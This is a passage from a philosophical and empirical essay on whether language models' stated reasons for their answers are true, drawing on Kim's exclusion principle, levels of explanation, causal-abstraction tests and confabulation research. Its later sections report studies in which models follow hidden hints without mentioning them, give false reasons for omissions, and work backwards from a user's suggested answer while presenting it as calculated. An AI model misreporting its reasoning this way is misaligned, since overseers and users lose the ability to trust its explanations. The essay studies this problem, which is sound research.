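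Beakley objects that Kim never defines "complete". If a complete explanation gives a sufficient cause, the two assassins are a counterexample, and Kim has to make an exception for them. If it lists every contributing cause, there can be only one by definition, and the principle is trivially true. Even someone who believes that an immaterial soul moves the body could accept it and add the soul to the list. Dellsén's rivals, described earlier, are exclusive in this second sense. That is enough for comparing hypotheses, but it does not determine whether a desire belongs on the list.

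Beakley thinks the best reading combines sufficiency with a suggestion from the philosopher Ned Block. Block suggests that two assassins may occasionally shoot at the same moment, but it would be very strange if every human action had two independent sufficient causes. Kim would then object only to systematic overdetermination. The principle still has some content on this reading, but it is a claim about what is plausible across many cases and can't settle a single case on its own.

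### Objections to the principle

Kim's argument for the principle starts from two claims about causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains that he accepted causal exclusion, the claim that no event has more than one sufficient cause at any given time. He also believed that a causal explanation is correct only if it reports a real causal relation. If both claims are true, it may seem to follow that an event has only one complete explanation.

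Sophie Gibb argues that this does not follow without a further principle about when two statements give the same explanation. One cause might have several explanations if a new description is enough to make a new explanation. She finds the two main defences of this principle implausible, but thinks a much weaker form of exclusion still creates a problem for people who believe the mind is not physical. Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend Kim in *Causas Excludentes* by deriving explanatory exclusion from causal exclusion and the assumption that claims of explanation are factual. They still find a role for psychological explanations of physical events, arguing that a mental property can be relevant to an explanation without being a cause, provided it has a basis in properties that are causes.

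*Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) discusses an example from Ausonio Marras that supports Gibb's point. The statements "the earthquake caused the building to collapse" and "the event that caused the building to collapse caused it to collapse" refer to the same causal relation, but only the first is informative. If they were the same explanation, anyone who knew the second would already know the first. It therefore seems better to allow more than one explanation for each causal relation, in which case causal exclusion alone does not limit us to one.

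Moore wants to strengthen Kim's principle. Kim originally accepted mental causes that depended on physical ones, but by 2005 he had dismissed this as a "gimmick". Moore thinks we should treat dependent explanations the same way. In his version of the principle, a causal relation has at most one complete explanation, so we can exclude even an explanation that depends on the complete one.

Moore imagines scientists who settle on another planet and speak only of H₂O, until after a generation they have forgotten the word "water". A visitor from Earth says the planet must have plenty of water, because the grass is growing so well. The visitor may need the word to understand what is happening, but the scientists' account had left out no fact. Moore concludes that explanations in terms of desires would be just as dispensable if desires were identical to neural events. He thinks such explanations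 are necessary only if mental properties are something over and above physical ones.

However, an explanation can be true even if we can do without it. The settlers could do without the statement that water makes the grass grow, but the visitor who makes it is not mistaken. Moore claims only that we can do without the extra explanation, so even his strong principle gives us no reason to call a self-report false just because researchers have a complete account of the circuit.

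In *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, McIntyre (2002) questions whether facts about dependence can tell us which explanations to accept. In 1984, Kim had separated the two issues, treating supervenience as a matter of what exists and explanation as a matter of what we can know. McIntyre argues that Kim, in his work on exclusion, came to accept only reductive explanations wherever supervenience holds. McIntyre suspects Kim of assuming that each science studies phenomena only as one particular vocabulary describes them, which Kim denied.

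McIntyre's reading is harsher than Kim's abstract, under which a dependent explanation can stand. But McIntyre quotes Kim's remark that everyday psychology and neuroscience try to explain the same things, so "one of them has to go". Kim's writings seem to support both readings. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, think that no standard version of Melden's reply entirely succeeds. But they also think that Kim can keep his principle only if he stops criticising non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without reducing to them.

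Another reply is that a sufficient cause is not always the one that made the difference. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's being red made the difference. Similarly, the man on the ladder might have climbed even if slightly different neurons had fired, as long as he still wanted his hat. James Woodward's interventionist theory supports this reply by treating a cause as something we could change to change the effect. The desire may pass this test better than the exact pattern of firing does.

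Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) describes a lively debate about whether interventionists are entitled to reject exclusion. One difficulty is that no experiment could isolate the effect of the man's desire, because nobody can remove it while leaving all his neurons unchanged. But requiring such an experiment seems too strict, since a triangle's redness explains why the pigeon pecked even though nobody can stop the triangle from being red while keeping it scarlet.

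### Applying the principle to a model's stated reason

Kim was writing about human action and did not extend his account to language models. His two conditions still help separate cases where a stated reason and a circuit can both explain an answer from cases where they cannot.

Suppose a model says it answered "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. The experiment that swapped Texas features for California ones suggests that this reason describes a real step in the computation. The reason is either that same step in other words or something that depends on it, so the self-report and the mechanistic explanation are not independent, and Kim's principle allows both.

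In the cosine problem, by contrast, the model worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8, which it presented as a calculated cosine. If working backwards was enough to produce the 0.8, the calculation it claimed to have done would have to be a second, independent cause. Kim's principle rules this out unless the 0.8 was overdetermined, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was.

The explanation about carrying the 1 falls between these cases. The graph for 95 has no carrying step, but it leaves out small contributions and describes an imitation of the model. So it is not complete in the sense Kim's principle requires, and carrying could still be a partial cause that the graph missed. Malcolm could imagine a complete science of the brain, but researchers who want to rule out a model's stated reason have to show that the circuit they found is sufficient. They could, for example,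 disable the rest of the model and check whether it still gives the same answer.

A feature that matches a model's stated reason may not have caused its behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request, says the request was dangerous, and has an active feature for danger. Like the pips in the orange, that feature could always be present when the model refuses but contribute nothing to the refusal. Researchers can test this by suppressing the feature, whereas Goldman could not suppress an intention. If the model then complies, the feature probably mattered. If it still refuses, either the feature did nothing or something else was also sufficient for the refusal.

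A self-report has causes of its own. If the man on the ladder later says "I wanted my hat", his saying so is a different event from his climb and needs a different explanation. Malcolm, Goldman and Kim disagree about whether the desire can explain the climb. Their dispute therefore bears only on whether the reason stated in a self-report can be true alongside the mechanism. It does not explain why the model produced that particular sentence, so a correct reason for "Austin" could still be ungrounded.

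A complete mechanistic explanation of the sentence does not make it false either. Malcolm admitted in his postscript that sounds tend to stop seeming like speech when we think of them as products of neural causes, especially if we imagine a technician controlling them. He was not sure whether this impression came from a misleading analogy. The impression is a poor reason to dismiss a self-report, because every sentence a model writes, accurate or not, has a mechanistic cause.

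## The view that both can be true at different levels

Kim held that an event can have two explanations only if one depends on the other or is incomplete. Explanatory pluralists don't consider a dependent explanation inferior. They hold that one event can have several correct explanations, and that someone who knows only the most detailed one may still be missing something.

### The case for levels

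In *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) use the example of a bushfire. If lightning started the fire, a discarded match almost certainly did not, so these two explanations tend to exclude each other. But lightning does not exclude climate change, which affects how often extreme weather occurs. Lightning explains the fire at the level of weather, and climate change explains it at the level of climate.

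The best-known levels in the study of the mind come from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

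Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition, which is the right operation partly because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. It may add decimal digits from right to left and carry, and it does this with gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure through a very different physical mechanism.

In Marr's terms, "the model added the two numbers" is a computational explanation of the answer 95. The account with one path for rough size and another for the last digit describes an algorithm, and the model's neurons and attention layers implement it. All three can be true. But carrying the 1 is also part of an algorithm, so it seems to belong at the same level as the two paths, and explanations at that level tend to exclude each other. Marr's levels therefore make it much easier to reconcile the two-path account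 with "I added them" than with "I carried the 1".

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued that a higher-level property can explain an event without directly producing it. Suppose a sealed flask cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule broke a particular bond in the glass, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit call the explanation by temperature a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that suitable electrical events happen without being one of them. Explaining the crack by temperature also shows that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed, which a description of the molecule's path leaves out.

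However, a property can ensure that a cause is present without explaining the effect. Having five pips ensures that one of Williamson's oranges contains the cure, but the pips cure nobody. The difference seems to be that the motion of the molecules makes up the water's temperature, while the orange's chemistry does not make up its pips. By the same reasoning, a model's stated reason explains its answer only if the internal states that produced the answer make up that reason.

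Philosophers have usually defended higher-level explanations by saying they are more general. In Hilary Putnam's example, a cubic peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a one-inch square hole but not a one-inch round one. The shapes explain this for pegs and boards of any rigid material, while calculating every atom's path explains it for only one peg and one board.

Potochnik (2010) argues in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived* that this defence fails for much of real science. A more general explanation is not always better. The most general explanation of why a room went dark would list everything that could have darkened it, from a burnt-out bulb to a gathering storm, and would tell us very little. The higher-level explanation is also often not the more general one. A geneticist might model the inheritance of two genes to explain how a trait spread, and the same model would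 cover other traits inherited the same way, whatever made them useful. An ecologist might explain the trait by the advantage it gave, and that explanation would cover species with quite different genes. Each explanation applies to cases the other does not, and which one is better depends on what the research is for.

Explanations of a model's answers can differ in the same way. An explanation of the final 5 in 95 based on the lookup feature for 6 and 9 also applies to the citation from *Polymer*, where nobody asked for a sum, but it may not apply to any other model. An explanation based on the user's request for a sum applies to any model that can add, but not to the citation. Someone repairing Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably want the first explanation, and someone comparing the model with a calculator might want the second.

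This is the strongest version of pluralism, because it doesn't treat the self-report as a less precise description of the circuit. However, while Potochnik lets the research context determine which of an event's causes to cite, a causal relationship that played no part in producing the event cannot explain it in any context.

### Is there one correct way to divide up a network?

Researchers who study the insides of models sometimes describe their aim as carving a network at its joints. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that this assumes a complex system has a single natural set of parts. Biologists don't assume this. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts are mechanistic, and the lower-level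 one is no more real. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also take biology as their model. They recommend breaking a capacity into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform each one, and repeating the process to produce an account with several levels. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone because some of its neurons responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Nobody could have seen this in a list of every connection in the network, even though the list would have contained it.

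The published circuit for 36+59 is a fairly high-level description. Lindsey and colleagues group related features by hand and call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Accepting such a diagram but rejecting a self-report merely because the report leaves out the neurons would be inconsistent.

However, a researcher's goals can settle only whether to study neurons or groups of features, not whether a particular group changed the answer.

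### Three things a self-report may be doing

We need to know what a self-report is meant to explain before asking whether it is true at some level. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) distinguish understanding why an answer is correct from seeing how a system obtained it.

A model's explanation of its answer may describe how the model computed it. If so, "I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens" is a claim about a sequence of events inside the model, and a circuit that computes the answer differently can be evidence against it.

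The model's explanation may instead be a justification of its answer. The steps then work like a proof that the sum is 95, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found the answer. Discoveries about the model's neurons therefore couldn't refute it, though a mistake in the arithmetic would.

The model may instead be describing how people usually solve such problems. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, which fits this reading well. The description would be wrong if schools taught a different method. But a model that says "I usually carry the 1" is making a claim about its own computation, and that claim can be false even with the word "usually".

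A model's self-report can conflict with a circuit only if it makes a claim about how the model computed its answer. The same sentence can make that claim or serve other purposes. "I carried the 1" looks like a record of events because it is in the first person and the past tense, but people also write this way when they are showing their working. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by asking specifically for a proof ("Show that 95 is correct") or about the computation ("Which intermediate results did you use to get 95?"). If the model still reports a carry in answer to the second question, it is much harder to read the report as a proof.

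Besold and Uckelman argue that an explanation given in practice need not be true, as long as it at least approximates the truth and helps the listener act in a more informed way. That may be a reasonable standard for a pupil checking a sum, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the model carried a digit, unless we can say what would make "it carried" a good approximation.

### How to test a higher-level description

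Causal abstraction is a mapping that shows that a simpler, high-level description behaves the same way under intervention as the detailed mechanism. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats such a mapping as the standard for calling an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network.

The researcher first writes the proposed description as a small causal model, made of variables and rules that connect them. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the variables could be City, State and Capital. The city determines the state, and the state determines the capital.

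The researcher then proposes which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable. This could be a group of features at a particular layer and token. It could also be a set of directions in activation space, since a concept need not line up with individual neurons.

The test itself uses two inputs, a base and a source. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, defines an interchange intervention as running a model on the base input while fixing some variables at the values they would have had on the source input. The researcher does this twice. In the small causal model, it means changing the value of one variable. In the network, it means copying the matching part of the activations from the source run into the base run and leaving everything else alone. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write this as

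h(new) = π h(source) + (I − π) h(base)

where h is the list of activations at the chosen place, π keeps only the part that is supposed to carry the variable, and I − π keeps the rest.

If the description is right, the causal model and the network should now give the same output. The researcher repeats the swap on many pairs of inputs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = number of pairs on which the two outputs match / number of pairs tested

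A multiple-choice question from Muratore and Mathis shows why this is a demanding test. The base question asks what colour coconuts are. Its four options are labelled X, C, P and A, and "brown" is second, so the right answer is C. The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its right answer is fourth. If the researcher has found the state that represents the position of the right answer, copying it from the source to the base should make the model answer A, the fourth label in the base question, even though A is not the right answer to either question. Copying a state that stored only the source's answer would produce D instead.

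Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on three open models as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding such states. The best method scored more than 90 per cent at the best layer of each model, so the test can be passed, at least when the variable is as simple as a position in a list.

### Texas as an intermediate step

The swap that Lindsey and colleagues made in the Dallas prompt is close to an interchange intervention, with the Oakland prompt as the source. In the causal model, changing State from Texas to California changes Capital from Austin to Sacramento, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer changed in the same way.

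Their other interventions also fit the causal model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that led the model to name a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. We would expect these results if the model works out which state it needs separately from what it has to say about that state.

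A self-report that cites Texas would therefore be a true coarse description of the computation, even though it mentions no features or layers.

The evidence is weaker than a high accuracy score over many pairs would be. Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Texas features below zero and turned on the California ones, rather than copying the source's activations exactly. When they tried features for places that were not US states, they had to push harder to change the answer. They also found that the two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a more direct route, such as a memorised answer. The report about Texas is therefore true but partial, and it would become false if the model added that it had reached Austin in no other way.

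### The carry test

Researchers can test the reply about carrying the 1 in the same way. Its causal model has a variable, Carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of that sum, and the tens digit comes from adding the two tens digits and Carry. For 36+59, the last digits add up to 15, so Carry is 1 and the tens digit is 3+5+1 = 9. If a researcher sets Carry to 0 and changes nothing else, the answer should be 85.

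Mueller and colleagues ran this test on other models. In their example, the base is 17+25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30+47, which does not. Copying the carry value from the source into the base should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Their best method produced the predicted answers 44 per cent of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 65 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. Muratore and Mathis later reached 46 and 64 per cent with a different method.

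These scores are less impressive than they look, because a swap that did nothing would score about 25 per cent. Half of the test pairs were random, and in about half of those the swap should have left the answer unchanged. In all the other pairs, the answer had to change. Muratore and Mathis measured 26 per cent for randomly chosen parts of the activations. The best result for Llama is about halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. Mueller and colleagues describe it as only a faint sign of success and regard the Gemma results as no better than chance.

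Dalton ran a similar test on Olmo-3 while it worked through sums in writing. He used 64 pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should have changed one digit and left the rest alone. The finished model gave exactly the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of pairs, and a version from earlier in training did so in 1.6 per cent. Every pair required a change, so a swap that had no effect would have scored zero.

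Reading a carry from a model's activations, as Dalton did, is much easier than changing it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reads information from Llama-3-8B's activations during addition, but warns that such readings do not show that the model uses the information or follows a carrying procedure.

Baeumel and colleagues obtained a more specific result in Llama 3 8B. While the model computed 347+231, which is 578, they replaced the activity of the neurons for the units digit with their activity on 347+415, where the units add up to 12. If those neurons also handled the carry, the answer should have become 582. The swap mostly favoured 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit. They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries, so this result does not rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model.

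All of these results come from other models, so the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku is still a proposal. An answer of 85 would not be enough to pass it, because the model also estimates the size of the sum, and lowering that estimate by ten could turn 95 into 85 without involving a carry. Using a source with no carry, such as 11+21, would distinguish the two explanations. Copying a real carry variable from it should still produce 85, while copying the size estimate should lower the answer to somewhere near 32. Copying the carry variable in the other direction, from 36+59 into 31+52, should also change 83 to 93.

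If an internal state behaves in this way, the model's reply would be a true but coarse description of how it computed 95, and the two paths would be part of a more detailed account of the same process. Otherwise, the reply is false as an account of the computation, though it still proves that 95 is right.

Failing to find a variable is weaker evidence than finding one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that their models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that their methods cannot pick out. Dalton adds that he may have intervened in the wrong places. Researchers can therefore be more confident that the reply is false if they have searched thoroughly and if the same methods find other variables in the same model. The methods did so in Llama-3.1 8B, where the best score for the position of the right answer was above 90 per cent.

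### Does pluralism excuse every self-report?

A critic may say that pluralism makes self-reports impossible to refute, because whenever a report fails to match the circuit, its defender can say the report is true at another level.

Causal abstraction rules out this move because anyone who says that carrying is a higher-level description of the two paths must identify the internal state that corresponds to the carry and predict what will happen when a researcher changes it. They should make this prediction before the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of their interventions.

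The same self-report can also be true of one network and false of another that gives the same answers, so it has content. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents a way to train a network so that its internal states realise a chosen causal model. If researchers trained a network this way to add column by column, "I carried the 1" would be a true account of its computation.

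A defender of this view may still say that the model was only showing why 95 is right. That may be the correct reading of the reply, but the defender is then no longer claiming that the reply describes the computation, and has no reason to use it as evidence of what happened inside the model.

A mechanistic explanation is less likely to contradict a very vague self-report. For example, "I worked it out from the two numbers" is true of almost any system that can add. Relatedly, Robertson and Wilson deny that leaving out detail is enough to create a level of explanation. Dropping decimal places from a measurement, for instance, gives a coarser description that explains nothing new. A vague report may likewise be true but explain nothing new.

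Some philosophers would rather abandon talk of levels altogether. Robertson and Wilson count Potochnik among them, since she later argued that there is no useful general notion of an explanatory level. The carry test requires only two descriptions, a mapping between them and a prediction about what an intervention will do, so it does not depend on such a notion.

The critic has a stronger case against reports that nobody yet knows how to turn into a causal model. A carry has two possible values, each implying a definite answer, but there is no such list of values for "I was trying to be helpful." Muratore and Mathis acknowledge a similar difficulty with their method, which requires the researcher to name the answers that a variable can produce. They expect this to be hard for more abstract variables. Pluralism shows that such a report and a circuit-level explanation could both be true, but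 it gives us no reason to believe the report.

If researchers could use any mapping between a network and an algorithm, however complicated, they might make the two appear to match even when the network does not use that algorithm. Muratore and Mathis therefore allow only linear mappings, because a successful test is weaker evidence when the mapping is more flexible. They note that even when a linear mapping passes, it may not be the only one that does.

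## The view that self-reports are invented after the fact

A self-report can be true at a coarse level, but few have passed a test that would show this. According to the confabulation view, most would fail. A confabulation is an explanation that sounds sincere but is based on what is plausible rather than on what happened. On this view, a model that explains its answer gives the kind of reason people usually give for such answers, and it is right only when that reason happens to be the real one.

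### What people say about their own choices

The argument comes from psychology, where Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it might have mattered.

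In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

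Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own responses by judging which causes would plausibly produce them, using theories they share with the people around them. If so, an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same explanations.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictional job applicant. Women read a long file about her in which five details varied, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence someone's ratings. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99.

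Both groups were right about what had influenced the ratings of intelligence. The readers' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were inaccurate, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of self-awareness if an observer could have matched it.

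The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants could have been responding to what seemed to be expected of them.

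*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the studies asked about a cause of the shoppers' decision process, the position of the stockings, rather than the process itself. Failing to notice that cause therefore does not show that introspection is unreliable. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does not vindicate the shoppers' answers, because someone who asks shoppers why they chose a pair usually wants to know the causes.

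A similar claim is that language models reproduce the explanations people write. Lindsey and colleagues proposed this for the reply about carrying the 1. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) uses "rationalisations" for explanations by people, or by models that have learned from people's explanations. It warns that they may help convince someone of a prediction but should not be used to explain the model. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, many human explanations were built from shared theories of what causes what. A model trained on those explanations would have learned the same theories, and would be in the same position as the observers who never saw the file.

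### Leaving out a cause and naming a false one

A student who says she named Tide because her mother uses it has left out the word pair, but her reason may still be true. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient, and that participants may have been right to think something else mattered more. About half of the students who gave the expected word would probably have given it without the cue, and nobody can tell which ones, so the student's report is at worst incomplete.

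All four pairs of stockings were the same, so a finer knit could not explain why anyone preferred the right-hand pair to the left-hand one. A shopper who cited the knit would be giving a false cause. A shopper who chose the right-hand pair because of its position but denied that position mattered would also be wrong.

A self-report contradicts a mechanistic explanation if it names a false cause or denies a real one. If it only omits a cause, it is still true but partial, unless it is presented as complete. Omissions can still do serious harm. If a model rejected a job applicant partly because of her sex and cited only her lack of experience, the stated reason might be true, but she would also want to know that her sex counted against her.

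### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known evidence about models comes from experiments that bias a model towards an answer and check whether it mentions the bias. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

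A 2025 study by Anthropic put the answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, according to Barez and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (2026) follows the same design. Its hints include a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, a statement that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata.

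Barez and colleagues call the reasoning in these experiments "actively misleading" because it presents a decision process other than the one that operated. But evidence that a hint affected the answer does not show that the written reasons had no effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes two ways a hint could act. It might lead to reasoning so illogical that the model would reject it without the hint, or it might add a slight bias that accumulates over many steps. In the second case, the written steps could all be causes of the answer. Without further tests, these results are best classified as omissions of the hint.

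*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers some support for this reading. It measures how often at least one sample mentions the hint when a model answers the same question many times. With the professor hint, the rate for one small model, Gemma-3-4B, reached almost 90 per cent at 16 samples, while the other two models tested stayed below 50 per cent. The hint was therefore often available to the process that wrote the reasoning, even when a particular sample omitted it. Samples that omit the hint are still incomplete, and a user normally sees only one sample.

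Hints have also become less useful as a test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models seldom follow them, which leaves little influence to report. They add in a summary of the paper that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures of 25 and 39 per cent therefore apply to models from early 2025, not to current ones.

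### When the stated reason is false

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found clearer examples of false attribution. They asked three open models for 50 different lists, each with one item that the model almost always included. For example, Einstein appeared in more than 99 per cent of the lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted into the model's reasoning a thought that it must avoid Einstein, and let it continue. In the extreme version, the reason given was hatred of humans, and in the mild version it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

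| Model | Item still listed (extreme) | Item still listed (mild) | Inserted reason given (extreme) | Inserted reason given (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The last two columns may understate how often models gave the real reason for an omission, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question after every insertion, which would include cases where the model had listed the item anyway. The understatement could matter for DeepSeek-R1 but makes little difference for the Qwen models.

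Instead of giving the inserted reason, the models often said that Einstein overshadows other scientists, or that they had prioritized people who worked mainly in the 20th century, a group that includes Einstein. Neither reason explains why they left him out, because they almost always listed him when no thought was inserted.

These replies are less clearly confabulations. Qwen3-235B could hardly have guessed the point about pseudoscientific groups from the list alone, so when it gave that reason, it was probably drawing on the inserted text. It gave the extreme reason much less often, although the two versions had almost the same effect on its lists. This looks more like withholding an unacceptable reason than lacking access to it. Hao and colleagues also found strong activity in directions associated with sycophancy and deception while the models wrote the false explanations. That is consistent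 with withholding, but it does not show what caused the false explanations.

Researchers can also test a stated reason by removing the problem it describes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave models short profiles of several candidates and asked which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out a film called *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again. The model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice.

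The results were mixed. In a run with three models and 387 items, only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate on 25 items, and only the irrelevant one did on 7. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. When the first three models chose from six candidates instead of four, the counts were 32 and 15, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

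The strongest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice in 36 items when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile, but in only 9 when he added it to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. The rejected candidate may simply be the runner-up, which any disturbance can move into first place.

These results suggest that the stated reason is sometimes a real but partial cause. When supplying the missing fact changes nothing, the reason may have been false, or the candidate's other faults may have been enough to rule it out. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile did contain the fact said to be missing. Even then, the model may have failed to use the fact, which may have affected its choice. Rastogi leaves open whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

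Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models explain their classifications by editing the text they had classified. A model first classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. It then tried to flip its own classification by changing the text as little as possible, and classified the new version. Across ten models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, each doubling in size went with an increase of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the classification.

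If a model's edit fails, the model has wrongly predicted what it would do, which casts doubt on the idea that the edited words were decisive. A successful edit is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because anyone can turn a negative review into a positive one by replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful", and the study did not compare the models' edits with an outsider's.

One result fits the confabulation view well. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits flipped the classification less often, so the explanations were also less faithful.

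Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, measured omissions and unwarranted mentions together. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan did so to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word, and if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out.

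Before any training for faithfulness, the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was close to zero in two models with 8 billion parameters. Some mentions of words that hadn't changed the answer may still be accurate, because a word can make an answer more likely without changing it.

### Reports that shift with the wording

Some self-reports describe a state without naming a cause. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model had to rate its discomfort from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the model to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

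After a model used the reset tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded at the task. Models might use the tool when their ratings are at a peak and would have fallen anyway, so Szeider also gave them a neutral tool for checking the system's status. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell by 1.48 points after it used the reset tool and did not fall after it used the neutral one. For GPT-5.1, which gave low ratings from the start, the difference between the tools was not statistically significant.

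Szeider then told the models to treat the tool's language as cosmetic and to rate only their progress on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still gave lower ratings after using the reset tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

The ratings were clearly a poor guide to progress on the task, but they may still have been accurate reports. Szeider points out that a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain. The tool's description could likewise have changed something inside the model, which the rating then reflected. The experiment shows that the wording affected the report, but not whether it did so by changing the state the report describes. The result is therefore not a clear case of either omission or false attribution.

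### What tracing adds

These experiments compare a model's outputs, so they can show that a stated reason is wrong but not what happened instead. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its internal computation. In the examples described earlier, the model did compute the square root of 64, but it got its value for the cosine of 23423 by working backwards from the user's suggested answer.

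The researchers tested this difference by changing the suggested answer. The model's reasoning on the cosine problem always ended at whatever number the user had suggested, while on the square-root problem it always reached the correct answer, sometimes after a little second-guessing. Suppressing the features for dividing 4 by 5 also made the model less likely to write 0.8 as the cosine.

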